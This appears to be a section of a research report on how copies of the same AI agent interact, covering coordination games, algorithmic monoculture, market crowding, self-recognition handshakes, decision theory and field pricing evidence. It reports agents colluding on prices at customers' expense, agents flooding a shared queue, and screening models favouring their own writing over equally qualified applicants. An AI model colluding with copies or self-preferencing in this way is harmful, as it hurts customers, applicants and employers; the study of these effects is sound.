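|---|---|---|
| Giving the same answer | 72% | 31% |
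| Giving different answers | 27% | 4% |

Copies would therefore be good at agreeing on a meeting place or a file format without discussing it. The models responded to the incentive to differ, but much less successfully than people did. Telling a model that it was facing an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on how often the answers matched. The next section covers copies that deliberately favour one another.

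Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that the other players ran the same model. Several open-weight models did well in two-player games that rewarded matching, but came close to the worst possible result when the players had to choose different actions. Two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark for independent play in nearly every type of two-player game. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the hosted models in larger groups, but Ezaki and colleagues' results, some of them with newer models, suggest that this success may not carry over.

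### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Copies can also share mistakes. The best-known analysis is Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which studies algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Earlier worries were mostly about rare shocks that make every copy fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm in normal conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

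In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Human evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one of three candidates is much stronger than the other two. A human evaluator ranks this candidate first 50% of the time, the algorithm does so 70% of the time, and both rank the candidate last otherwise.

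- If both firms use people, they miss the strong candidate only when both evaluators are wrong, which happens 25% of the time. One of the firms hires the candidate in the other 75% of cases, so each has a 37.5% chance.
- If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance is 70% when it hires first. When it hires second, its chance is 35%, because the other firm's evaluator must first have missed the candidate. Its average rises to 52.5%, and the other firm's falls to 32.5%.
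- If both firms use the algorithm, a mistake makes both of them pass over the strong candidate. One of them hires the candidate 70% of the time, so each has a 35% chance.

Each firm has a better chance with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Its chance is 52.5% instead of 37.5% if the other uses a person, and 35% instead of 32.5% if the other uses the algorithm. But when both use the algorithm, each has a lower chance (35%) than when both use people (37.5%), so the choice is a social dilemma. The total of the two firms' chances is highest, at 85%, when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a person.

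Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for human evaluators of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. A firm that hires second then does better with its own independent ranking than with the next candidate in the ranking its rival used. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

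The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a person. By the first condition, if one firm uses the algorithm, the other prefers a person. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the second firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, that firm then does worse than it would if both firms used people. If the algorithm is slightly better than this, both firms adopt it but are still worse off than if both had used people. In the simplified example, this happens when the algorithm's accuracy is between 67% and 75%. Above 75%, both firms gain from adopting it.

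The losses from sharing an algorithm can be very small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with three firms in which each firm's expected payoff falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and one with two firms in which welfare falls by about 4%. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in another case with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by using the same algorithm as its rival.

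Later research has mostly qualified the result. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss of welfare in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a serious risk there. But a measure of total welfare can miss harm to individuals. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Peng and Garg found in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants find suitable matches but makes outcomes much more variable for high-risk individuals.

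*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to what the agents do. The agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether they stayed that way depended on the market's rules. A static model like the hiring example can't show how market responses might reduce this similarity.

### Anthropic's groups of identical agents

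Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several cases of copies acting alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and over half chose a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

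Those agents had no reason to want the same name or project, but in another experiment the agents had competing interests. They managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth, and with no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. Each agent had a selfish reason to ask more often, and because they all responded in the same way, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests in one run, or about one in 20,000.

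In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. But in a pricing game with three to eight sellers, acting alike helped the agents. Sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a direct channel, sellers used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

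The agents in these runs were identical, but it is unclear how much that contributed to the results. Anthropic reports no comparable runs with mixed models, and agents of different designs might also learn to match prices that everyone can see. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models, but it still expects them to act more alike than people would.

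### Trading strategies that crowd themselves

In a financial market, how crowded a strategy is depends on how much money follows it. One program that manages a billion dollars can have the same effect as a thousand copies that manage a million dollars each.

In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) simulated a market for one stock and one bond with three trading strategies. Value investors buy the stock when it looks cheap relative to its expected dividends. Trend followers buy when its price has been rising. Noise traders buy and sell largely at random. Each strategy reinvests its profits, so its wealth is analogous to the number of copies of an agent design. Farmer had proposed this approach in *Market force, ecology and evolution*, which describes how exploiting a pattern for profit makes it disappear.

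Scholl and colleagues measured how the return of each of the three strategies changes as more money follows any one of them. The table shows how many percentage points each return changes when one strategy's share of the money rises by one percentage point, near the mix where all three earn the same.

| Return of | More money with noise traders | More money with value investors | More money with trend followers |
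|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Every strategy reduces its own return as it grows and increases the returns of the other two. Crowding hurts trend followers most and barely affects noise traders. On average, these effects push the market toward a mix of about 43% noise traders, 34% value investors and 23% trend followers, where each earns about 2% a year.

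Because of luck, that mix is a poor forecast of strategies' shares, which were often more than 20% away from it even after 200 simulated years. Investors can't easily tell a good strategy from a lucky one. Scholl and colleagues estimate that it would take about 400 years of returns to confirm that a strategy was 20% better, after adjusting for risk, than holding the whole market. Prices also became much more volatile when value investors lost money while trend followers had a lot of it.

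*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that crowding among AI traders with similar data and models could replace the stable mix with two possible outcomes. The market's history would then determine which strategy takes over. The section on real markets also covers crowded trades.

### Testing for crowding

Measuring payoffs in different mixes of designs can reveal crowding, as long as the mixes include the largest share expected for each design. In the worked example, 10 copies of the fast design would get a perfect score when tested. A developer who can't afford to run 100 agents could run 10 and cut the fast server's capacity to three requests. The test needs a realistic ratio of agents to capacity, because any design looks good when there is room for every agent.

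Another test measures how often copies make the same mistake. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between forecasters running the same model, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2.

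Mixing models therefore helps only to a limited extent, and it may help less as models improve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) compared how seven models would trade in 64 situations. After removing each model's response to the gap between price and true value, they found that more capable models made more similar trades. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how similar their trades were, so buying from a second supplier doesn't guarantee variety.

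Similar trades weren't always harmful. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with copies of one model in a simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. But when every copy read the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. A crowding test should therefore include runs where all the copies receive the same wrong information.

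Testing agents one at a time can miss this problem. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. In some groups every agent got the same number, and in others the numbers differed. Each number appeared equally often overall. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups with different numbers spread their requests across both servers and completed more jobs. Across all groups, the proportion of agents that chose each server hardly changed, so the gain came from agents in the same group making different choices at the same time.

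### Restoring variety

So one remedy is to give copies different inputs. Ballestero and colleagues found that answers also differed more often when they paired different models, gave copies different personas, raised the temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random), or told a model to list many valid answers before picking one at random. But a higher temperature made copies worse at agreeing when they needed to, so it isn't a good default for every task.

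Further training may not help. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues show in *The Symmetry Trap* that when agents share the same parameters, the usual way of training them preserves that symmetry and often leads to a worse outcome than they could have reached.

A model may not use a source of randomness even when it is given one. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, each agent could use a private random number, but only 58% of the stronger model's choices matched the obvious rule (pick A if the number is below one half), compared with the 50% expected by chance. The numbers made the stronger agents' choices less similar in two of the three mixes where the researchers could measure this, but didn't restore the model's advantage. Ordinary code that draws the number and makes the choice would be more reliable.

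How much randomness a design needs also depends on how many copies are running. In the worked example, each copy should choose the fast server 60% of the time with 50 copies running, but only 30% of the time with 100. A rate that suits the product's launch will be wrong once the product becomes popular, and a copy may not know how many others are running.

Even with the right rate, a randomising design is vulnerable to competitors. If 99 agents choose the fast server 30% of the time, a newcomer that always chooses it earns about 0.94 points, while each of the others earns about 0.63. If users copy the higher earner, its design spreads and the fast server becomes crowded again.

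The server's owner can prevent this by charging for access. With a fee of 0.49 points per request, the always-fast design stops spreading at 30 copies, because a 31st would earn 0.48 after the fee, less than the 0.5 it would earn from the fallback. The agents together still earn only about 50 points, but the owner collects another 14.7 that would otherwise be lost to crowding.

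## Copies that recognise one another

In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators die out if agents meet at random, because defecting earns more against both a cooperator (5 rather than 3) and a defector (1 rather than 0). Cooperation can still spread if copies deal mostly with each other, or if they can recognise each other and cooperate only among themselves.

### Meeting one's own kind

Assortment is the extent to which copies of a design meet each other more often than chance would have it. Suppose an agent meets its own design with probability *r*, and otherwise meets someone picked at random from the population. If cooperators have a share *x*, the chance that the next opponent cooperates is

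*r* + (1 − *r*)*x* for a cooperator, and (1 − *r*)*x* for a defector

*r* is the share of a cooperator's partners that are cooperators minus the share of a defector's partners that are, so an analyst can estimate it from records of who dealt with whom. If those shares are 60% and 20%, *r* is 0.4.

A cooperator earns 3 times its chance of meeting a cooperator. A defector earns 1 plus 4 times its own chance. Subtracting gives the cooperators' lead:

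3*r* − 1 − (1 − *r*)*x*

When cooperators are rare (*x* close to zero), their share grows if *r* is above 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates, their lead is 4*r* − 2, so they take over completely only if *r* is above 1/2. If *r* is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two designs coexist, because defectors find more victims as cooperators become common. The lead is zero when the cooperators' share is (3*r* − 1)/(1 − *r*).

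| Assortment (*r*) | Where the mix settles |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | All defectors |
| 0.35 | 8% cooperators |
| 0.40 | 33% cooperators |
| 0.45 | 64% cooperators |
| Above 0.50 | All cooperators |

Repeated play needs far less assortment. In the worked case, Tit for Tat earns 30 against its own copies and 9 against defectors, which earn 10 from each other. With these payoffs, it grows from any share if *r* is above 1/21, or about 5%. A firm would be at roughly that level if its agents did one deal in twenty with each other and the rest at random, even if no agent knew who its partner was.

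Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull reached a more general result in *Homo Moralis* (2013) about which goals selection favours when agents act on their goals but cannot see one another's. They found that selection favours agents that put weight *r* on what they would earn if their opponent did the same as they do, and the remaining weight on their own payoff. Against a defector, such an agent compares 3*r* for cooperating with 1 for defecting. Against a cooperator, it compares 3 for cooperating with 5 − 4*r* for defecting. Cooperating becomes the better choice above *r* = 1/3 in the first case and *r* = 1/2 in the second, the same thresholds as before. Selection can thus favour agents that act on something like a moral rule, even though it depends only on what they earn.

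### Secret handshakes

Copies that meet at random can get the same benefit if they can recognise each other. The economist Arthur Robson described the simplest way in 1990 and called it the secret handshake. Before a one-round game, a newcomer sends a signal that nobody else uses. It cooperates with anyone who sends the signal back and defects against the rest.

This newcomer earns 1 against a defector, as defectors do against each other, and 3 against its own copy. A single copy therefore does as well as the incumbents, and two copies do better, so the newcomer needs no minimum number of copies to avoid falling behind.

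Handshakers are vulnerable to mimics. A design that sends the signal and then defects earns 5 against a handshaker, while handshakers earn only 3 from each other. The mimic spreads from a single copy until everyone sends the signal and nobody cooperates. A new design with a different signal can then start the process again.

Mimicry pays less in a repeated game, where the victim can retaliate. In such games the opening moves can serve as the signal. One program, Collective Strategy, cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. If its opponent does the same, it cooperates from then on until the opponent defects. Otherwise it defects for the rest of the match. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, it should earn the following:

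| Opponent of Collective Strategy | Collective Strategy earns | The opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Tit for Tat | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| Always-defect | 9 | 14 |
| A mimic that makes the same opening moves, then defects | 11.2 | 15.2 |

Because of the handshake, two copies of Collective Strategy earn 28.2 points each, 1.8 fewer than two Tit for Tats. Once nearly everyone runs Collective Strategy, a newcomer must earn more than 28.2 to spread, and both Tit for Tat and the mimic earn far less. Tit for Tat would have to reach 54% of the population before it could spread. Unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of Tit for Tats and let defectors spread, but they earn only 3 points in a population of Collective Strategy.

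All of this depends on the retaliation. A similar program called Handshake makes the same opening moves but keeps cooperating afterwards whatever the opponent does, so the mimic earns 44.4 against it and would spread at once.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, tested both programs in a much larger field of 164 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They set every pair against each other in populations of 2 to 14 agents and ran the Moran process until one strategy was left. In populations of 14, Collective Strategy was the hardest incumbent to displace. Averaged over all rivals, a single newcomer displaced it in 0.16% of attempts, compared with the 7% that would if the two strategies earned equal payoffs.

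The next two places went to strategies that the researchers had evolved by computer. They had repeatedly altered small programs and kept those most likely to take over a population when they started as half of it. Both programs developed a handshake, although the researchers had not asked for one. The first cooperates twice, defects once, and then cooperates with an opponent that made the same moves. The other recognises its copies after one cooperation and two defections.

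Handshakers were less successful at invading. The best invader, which had no apparent handshake, took over from a single copy in 21% of attempts, while Collective Strategy ranked 23rd. A handshake must include a defection to differ from plain cooperation, and that defection spoils the match with incumbents that would have cooperated. Knight and colleagues suggest that a program given its share of the population could cooperate generally while rare and switch to a handshake once common.

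Their matches had no noise apart from the randomness of some strategies. The researchers expect simple handshakes to be brittle because an accidental move during the opening could stop two copies from recognising each other. A strategy can also mistake a different design for a copy of itself. Collective Strategy cooperates with Handshake, for example, because both open with the same moves.

A University of Southampton team used the best-known handshake in a 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. The team entered 60 of the 223 programs. Its programs identified one another by their first five to ten moves, after which one of the pair defected for the rest of the match while the other cooperated. The programs that cooperated in these matches defected against outsiders to lower rivals' scores. Southampton took the first three places, and many of its other entries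 finished near the bottom.

The strategy suited a contest that ranked entries by their individual scores, but whether it counts as a success depends on what people copy. If they copy single programs, the sacrificial ones disappear first, and the winners then lose the partners that gave them their points. If they copy whole teams, the team's average score matters, and a pair that earns 5 and 0 averages 2.5 a round, less than the 3 each would earn if both cooperated.

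### Programs that read each other's code

A signal is easy to imitate because the sender can give it and then do anything, whereas a program's source code governs what it does next. Suppose two programs play a single round and each can read the other's code before moving.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No mimic can exploit it, since a program with the same code does the same thing. But even the smallest difference in the code prevents cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy with one changed comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs.

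In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted programs that would cooperate more widely without becoming exploitable. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. It uses proof because two programs that simply simulated each other would nest simulations forever.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, which shows that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. A proof that two FairBots cooperate would make them cooperate, and the system can prove this from their code. A proof that they cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.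 The two needn't be written in the same programming language. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026).

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn it 5 points. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and also that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot.

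Barasz and colleagues didn't model populations, but the payoffs follow from how the programs treat each other. This is what a newcomer needs in order to spread when agents meet at random:

| Newcomer | Among defectors | Among CliqueBots | Among FairBots | Among PrudentBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot with different code | Two copies | Over half the population | Over half | Over half |
| FairBot | Two copies | Over half | Luck (payoffs tie) | Luck |
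| PrudentBot | Two copies | Over half | Luck | Luck |
| CooperateBot | Can't spread | Can't spread | Luck | Can't spread |

CliqueBots are hard to correct because they treat a corrected version as a stranger. If the developer updates a few copies at a time, the updated ones earn 1 in nearly every match while the old ones earn 3, so users would reject the correction. The developer therefore has to update more than half of the population at once. FairBots can be updated gradually, because an updated FairBot still cooperates with the old ones and loses nothing.

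FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators (CooperateBots), so they can become more common by chance, as they can with Tit for Tat. Once CooperateBots make up more than half of the population, defectors can spread. PrudentBot prevents this because CooperateBots earn nothing when they play against it.

However, no program is best in every population. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with one that always defects. PrudentBot does badly against TrollBot, and any design would do badly against a program written to punish some feature of its code.

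Proof searches can also take too long to be practical. A program that needs less computation cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. The small chance of cooperating without simulating ensures that the chain of simulations ends. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that two such programs cooperate even if they use different probabilities. *Math for AI safety* reports that supporters consider simulation more robust than proofs.

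Language models can predict how a program will behave by reading its code, but this is less reliable than a proof. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether a given program would always cooperate with a constant cooperator over ten rounds, the best model was right 88% of the time. In their populations of code-reading agents, described earlier, all-cooperative and all-deceptive outcomes were both stable. Few companies would publish the weights and prompts of an agent that bargains for their customers, and an opponent would also need to know that the published version was the one running.

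### Cooperating with copies that can't be identified

Copies might cooperate without signalling or reading each other's code, because each expects the others to reason as it does. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and know that they think alike. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other twin does.

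An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its act will cause. Its act can't affect what its twin does, so it defects, and both twins get $1,000. An agent following functional decision theory asks which conclusion of the reasoning it shares with its twin would be best, so both cooperate. Timeless and updateless decision theory, which are earlier, related theories, lead to the same choice, and "functional agents" can refer to followers of all three.

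Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists a problem for this view called 2TDT-1CDT. A population is made up mostly of functional agents, with a few causal ones. The agents all know the proportions but can't tell which agents are which. They meet at random and play one round.

Let *p* be the share of functional agents. If they cooperate, each has a chance *p* of meeting another cooperator and earns 3*p* on average. If they defect, everyone defects and earns 1. They therefore cooperate if *p* is above 1/3. A causal agent defects, so when functional agents cooperate it earns 5 from them and 1 from other causal agents, an average of 1 + 4*p*.

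| Share of functional agents | Each functional agent earns | Each causal agent earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.44 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.04 |
| Below 33% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Causal agents earn 1 + *p* points more than functional agents as long as the functional agents cooperate. If users copy whichever agents earn more, the functional share falls to one third. Functional agents then stop cooperating and every agent earns 1 point, so selection stops before functional agents die out. Causal agents lose the most when cooperation ends, dropping from 2.33 points to 1.

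Choosing alike therefore doesn't give agents the same advantage as meeting their own kind more often. Functional agents know that their choices are linked, but they still play a fraction 1 − *p* of their matches against defectors, as ordinary cooperators would. If *r* were above 1/2, the same agents would take over.

### Whether losing counts against the theory

One reply to Dai is that his result depends entirely on the agents' identities being hidden. A commenter points out that you always have an advantage if others think their choices are linked with yours and you know they aren't. If functional agents could recognise causal ones, they would defect against them and earn 1 + 2*p*, while the causal agents would earn 1.

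Recognition needn't be perfect. Suppose functional agents spot a causal agent with probability *q* and never mistake one another for causal agents. They then earn more than the causal agents if

*q* is greater than (1 + *p*) / (1 + 3*p*)

If functional agents can spot enough of the causal agents, they push them out once their own share of the population passes a threshold. Spotting 51% of causal agents is enough when 90% of the population is functional, but they have to spot 60% when only half is.

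This explains why the causal agents win, but it doesn't show that Dai's puzzle is harmless. People often recommend functional decision theory on the grounds that its followers end up richer, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare theories by the utility that agents achieve. By that standard, a causal agent in a group with two functional agents has no reason to convert. It earns 5 as it is, and would earn 3 if it converted and all three cooperated.

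Another commenter doubts that any theory could pass such a test. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Any sensible agent swerves for a rock, which can't swerve. Two copies of an ideal agent would have to split the gains evenly, so a rock does better against the ideal agent than another copy of that agent does. Dai answers that a rock isn't a decision theory and never has to consider switching to a different one, whereas the causal agent can consider switching and decline.

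Yudkowsky and Soares call a dilemma unfair if it rewards agents directly for their decision procedure, but fair if the rewards depend on what agents do or are accurately predicted to do. 2TDT-1CDT looks fair by that test, since payoffs depend only on the two moves. But the agents' options differ. A causal agent can defect while the functional agents keep cooperating. If a functional agent concludes that it should defect, so do all the others, and it earns 1, so cooperating is its best choice whenever *p* is above 1/3. Losing ground to causal agents therefore isn't evidence that it chose badly, but it does undercut the claim that choosing well will make a design spread.

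### Telling a model that it faces a copy

Language models are a natural test of these ideas because two agents can run on the same weights. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent had 10 points a round, and every point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. The researchers told some agents that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing their own model. In the two-player experiments, the claim that they were playing their own model was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 played Qwen3.

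The effect depended on the agents' other instructions. When both were told to favour collective welfare, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if they thought they were playing against themselves. When both were told to be selfish, the results table shows them contributing 2.0 to 3.3 points more, although Long and Teplica report the opposite in one passage of the text. They then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning. The differences in these pairings shrank to less than 0.7 points, and some changed sign. If a preference for one's own name disappears when the prompt is reworded, copies could not rely on it to recognise and cooperate with one another.

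Whether a model cooperates seems to depend more on whether it expects the other agent to decide as it does than on whether that agent is a copy. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. When the other agent's choices matched their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy.

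In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) varied that expectation by telling nine models that the other agent's decision-making was 0%, 10% or some higher percentage similar to theirs. The models then played a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Without such a statement, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all above that.

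The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff, not the other agent's welfare. Many models treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice as they did. Kundu and colleagues turned this into a theory in which an agent considering a different move expects the other agent to switch too with probability *b*. In their game, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. Cooperation is then the only stable choice if *b* is above 1/2. The researchers also raised the benefits of cooperation, which lowered the predicted threshold to 20% and then to about 10%. Three of the five models they retested then cooperated nearly always once the score reached 10% to 30%.

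With the payoffs used elsewhere in this report (5, 3, 1 and 0), the same theory gives thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2, the same as assortment. The match is only mathematical, because *r* describes whom an agent meets, while *b* is a belief that may be wrong. An agent that acts on a mistaken *b* is easy to exploit.

The models were easy to mislead. They responded similarly whether the score came from a test of moral reasoning, a personality questionnaire or an exam. When it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as mostly meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Three of the nine models cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. A mimic would therefore need only a false score to get the models to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini could show a genuine score and defect while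 the others cooperated, much like the causal agent in Dai's problem.

Kundu and colleagues also measured how similar the models actually were and gave them the scores when they played each other. The models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores were based on moral or personality questions, but almost none when they were based on a hard exam, because the models' exam answers differed too much. When each model read the other's exam answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, it gave much higher scores, and the models achieved 62% of the possible gain. Similarity produced far less cooperation with three players than with two.

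More cooperation among copies can harm others. The Claude sellers that matched each other's prices to the penny were cooperating at their customers' expense.

### How training can teach copies to defect

The causal reasoning that wins in Dai's problem can also win during training. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and makes the reasoning in the better attempts more likely. Suppose the task is a dilemma between identical copies, in which a copy that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 2. If the trainer grades each attempt against the other attempts in its group, a defecting attempt scores 1 point more than a cooperating one, whatever the mix. Training then works like the replicator equation with no assortment, applied to lines of reasoning instead of agents.

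Researchers tried this in 2026 with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using 32 versions of the dilemma. The training also affected the model's answers outside the training task. In open discussion, the model became 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from the view that favours cooperating with a twin to the causal view, and two changed the other way.

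The set-up was deliberately extreme, and ordinary training rarely consists of dilemmas between twins. The trainer also chooses the grading rule, and if it more often paired attempts that made the same move, training would favour cooperation once *r* exceeded 1/2. Without such training, models may instead shift towards cooperation as they become more capable. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models leaned more towards the view that favours cooperating with a twin.

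### Screening software that prefers its own writing

A model that prefers text that reads like its own can favour its copies without being told who they are. Job applicants use language models to polish their resumes, and employers use them to screen the results. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite 2,245 resumes that people had written before such tools were common, then asked the models to choose between versions.

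Most models chose their own version of a resume much more often than the human-written one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written resumes. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

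This gives a model positive frequency dependence. The more employers screen with it, the more an applicant gains by writing with it. Xu and colleagues warn that the style of the dominant models could become locked in. However, an advantage over human writing would help any model that writes in a similar style. For one model to displace another, it has to rate its own text above its rival's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own resumes over GPT-4o's and, more strongly, over Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference between models.

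Given those results, an applicant who doesn't know whether an employer screens with DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o should write with DeepSeek-V3, because it gives an advantage if the screener is DeepSeek-V3 and no consistent disadvantage if it is GPT-4o. Self-preference therefore helps a design spread among applicants even when its rival is neutral. The employer, however, gets a worse shortlist and may never find out.

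Two simple remedies reduced models' preference for their own text over human writing by 17% to 63%. One was to instruct the model to ignore where a resume came from and judge only its content. The other was to take a majority vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognising their own writing.

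## Evidence from agents competing in real markets

In a simulation, an analyst can test any mix of designs and record what each one earns. In a real market, firms choose their own designs, partly because of conditions that also affect profits directly, and usually keep those designs secret.

### Why field data can mislead

Suppose half of all towns with two petrol stations are growing. Margins there rise by 2 cents a litre, while margins in the other towns stay the same. Station owners can buy pricing software that does nothing at all. Owners in growing towns have more money to spend, so 60% of them buy it, against 10% elsewhere. An analyst who compares the towns would find this:

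| Stations with the software | Average rise in margins |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 cents |
| One | 1.5 cents |
| Both | 1.9 cents |

Growth leads more stations to buy the software and also raises their margins, so the software appears to earn more as more stations use it, which could be mistaken for positive frequency dependence. Economists try to correct for this with an instrument, something that makes firms more likely to adopt a design but doesn't otherwise affect what they earn.

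Shocks that hit everyone at once also make it hard to tell whether copies of a strategy hurt each other. If all the funds that follow one strategy lose money in the same week, their trades may have pushed prices against each other, or the same news may have hurt each fund separately. When firms keep their software secret, analysts can't count the copies.

A convincing study would measure how the same design performs as the number of copies in its market changes for reasons unrelated to profit. It would report earnings separately for the users of each design, after subtracting what they paid for it, because an average across designs can hide one group's gain at another's expense. The ideal experiment would randomly assign each market a share of sellers who get the design, such as 10% in some markets and 90% in others. Project Deal's mixed markets all had an even split, so they covered only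 one mix.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) came close to this with ordinary market data. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public register in real time, so the researchers had prices for every station from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software that learns from past sales and competitors' prices became widely available there in 2017, but stations don't disclose whether they use it.

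The researchers therefore inferred adoption from behaviour. For each station, they looked for the week with the sharpest break in each of three measures: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival's change. More than 13,000 stations had a significant break in at least one measure, but such a break could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if two measures broke within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations (3,323) met this test, and over half of the breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017.

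The researchers used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted the software as an instrument for a station's own adoption. Brands can train staff and subsidise new technology, so a station is more likely to adopt when its brand supports the software, whatever is happening in its own town. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to have adopted. For towns with two stations, the researchers multiplied the two brands' shares to predict whether both stations would adopt.

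| Who adopted | Change in average margin per litre |
|---|---|
| A station with no competitor in its postcode | No significant change |
| A station with competitors | +0.9 cents (11%) |
| One of two stations in a postcode | No change across the two |
| Both of two stations in a postcode | +3.2 cents (38%) |

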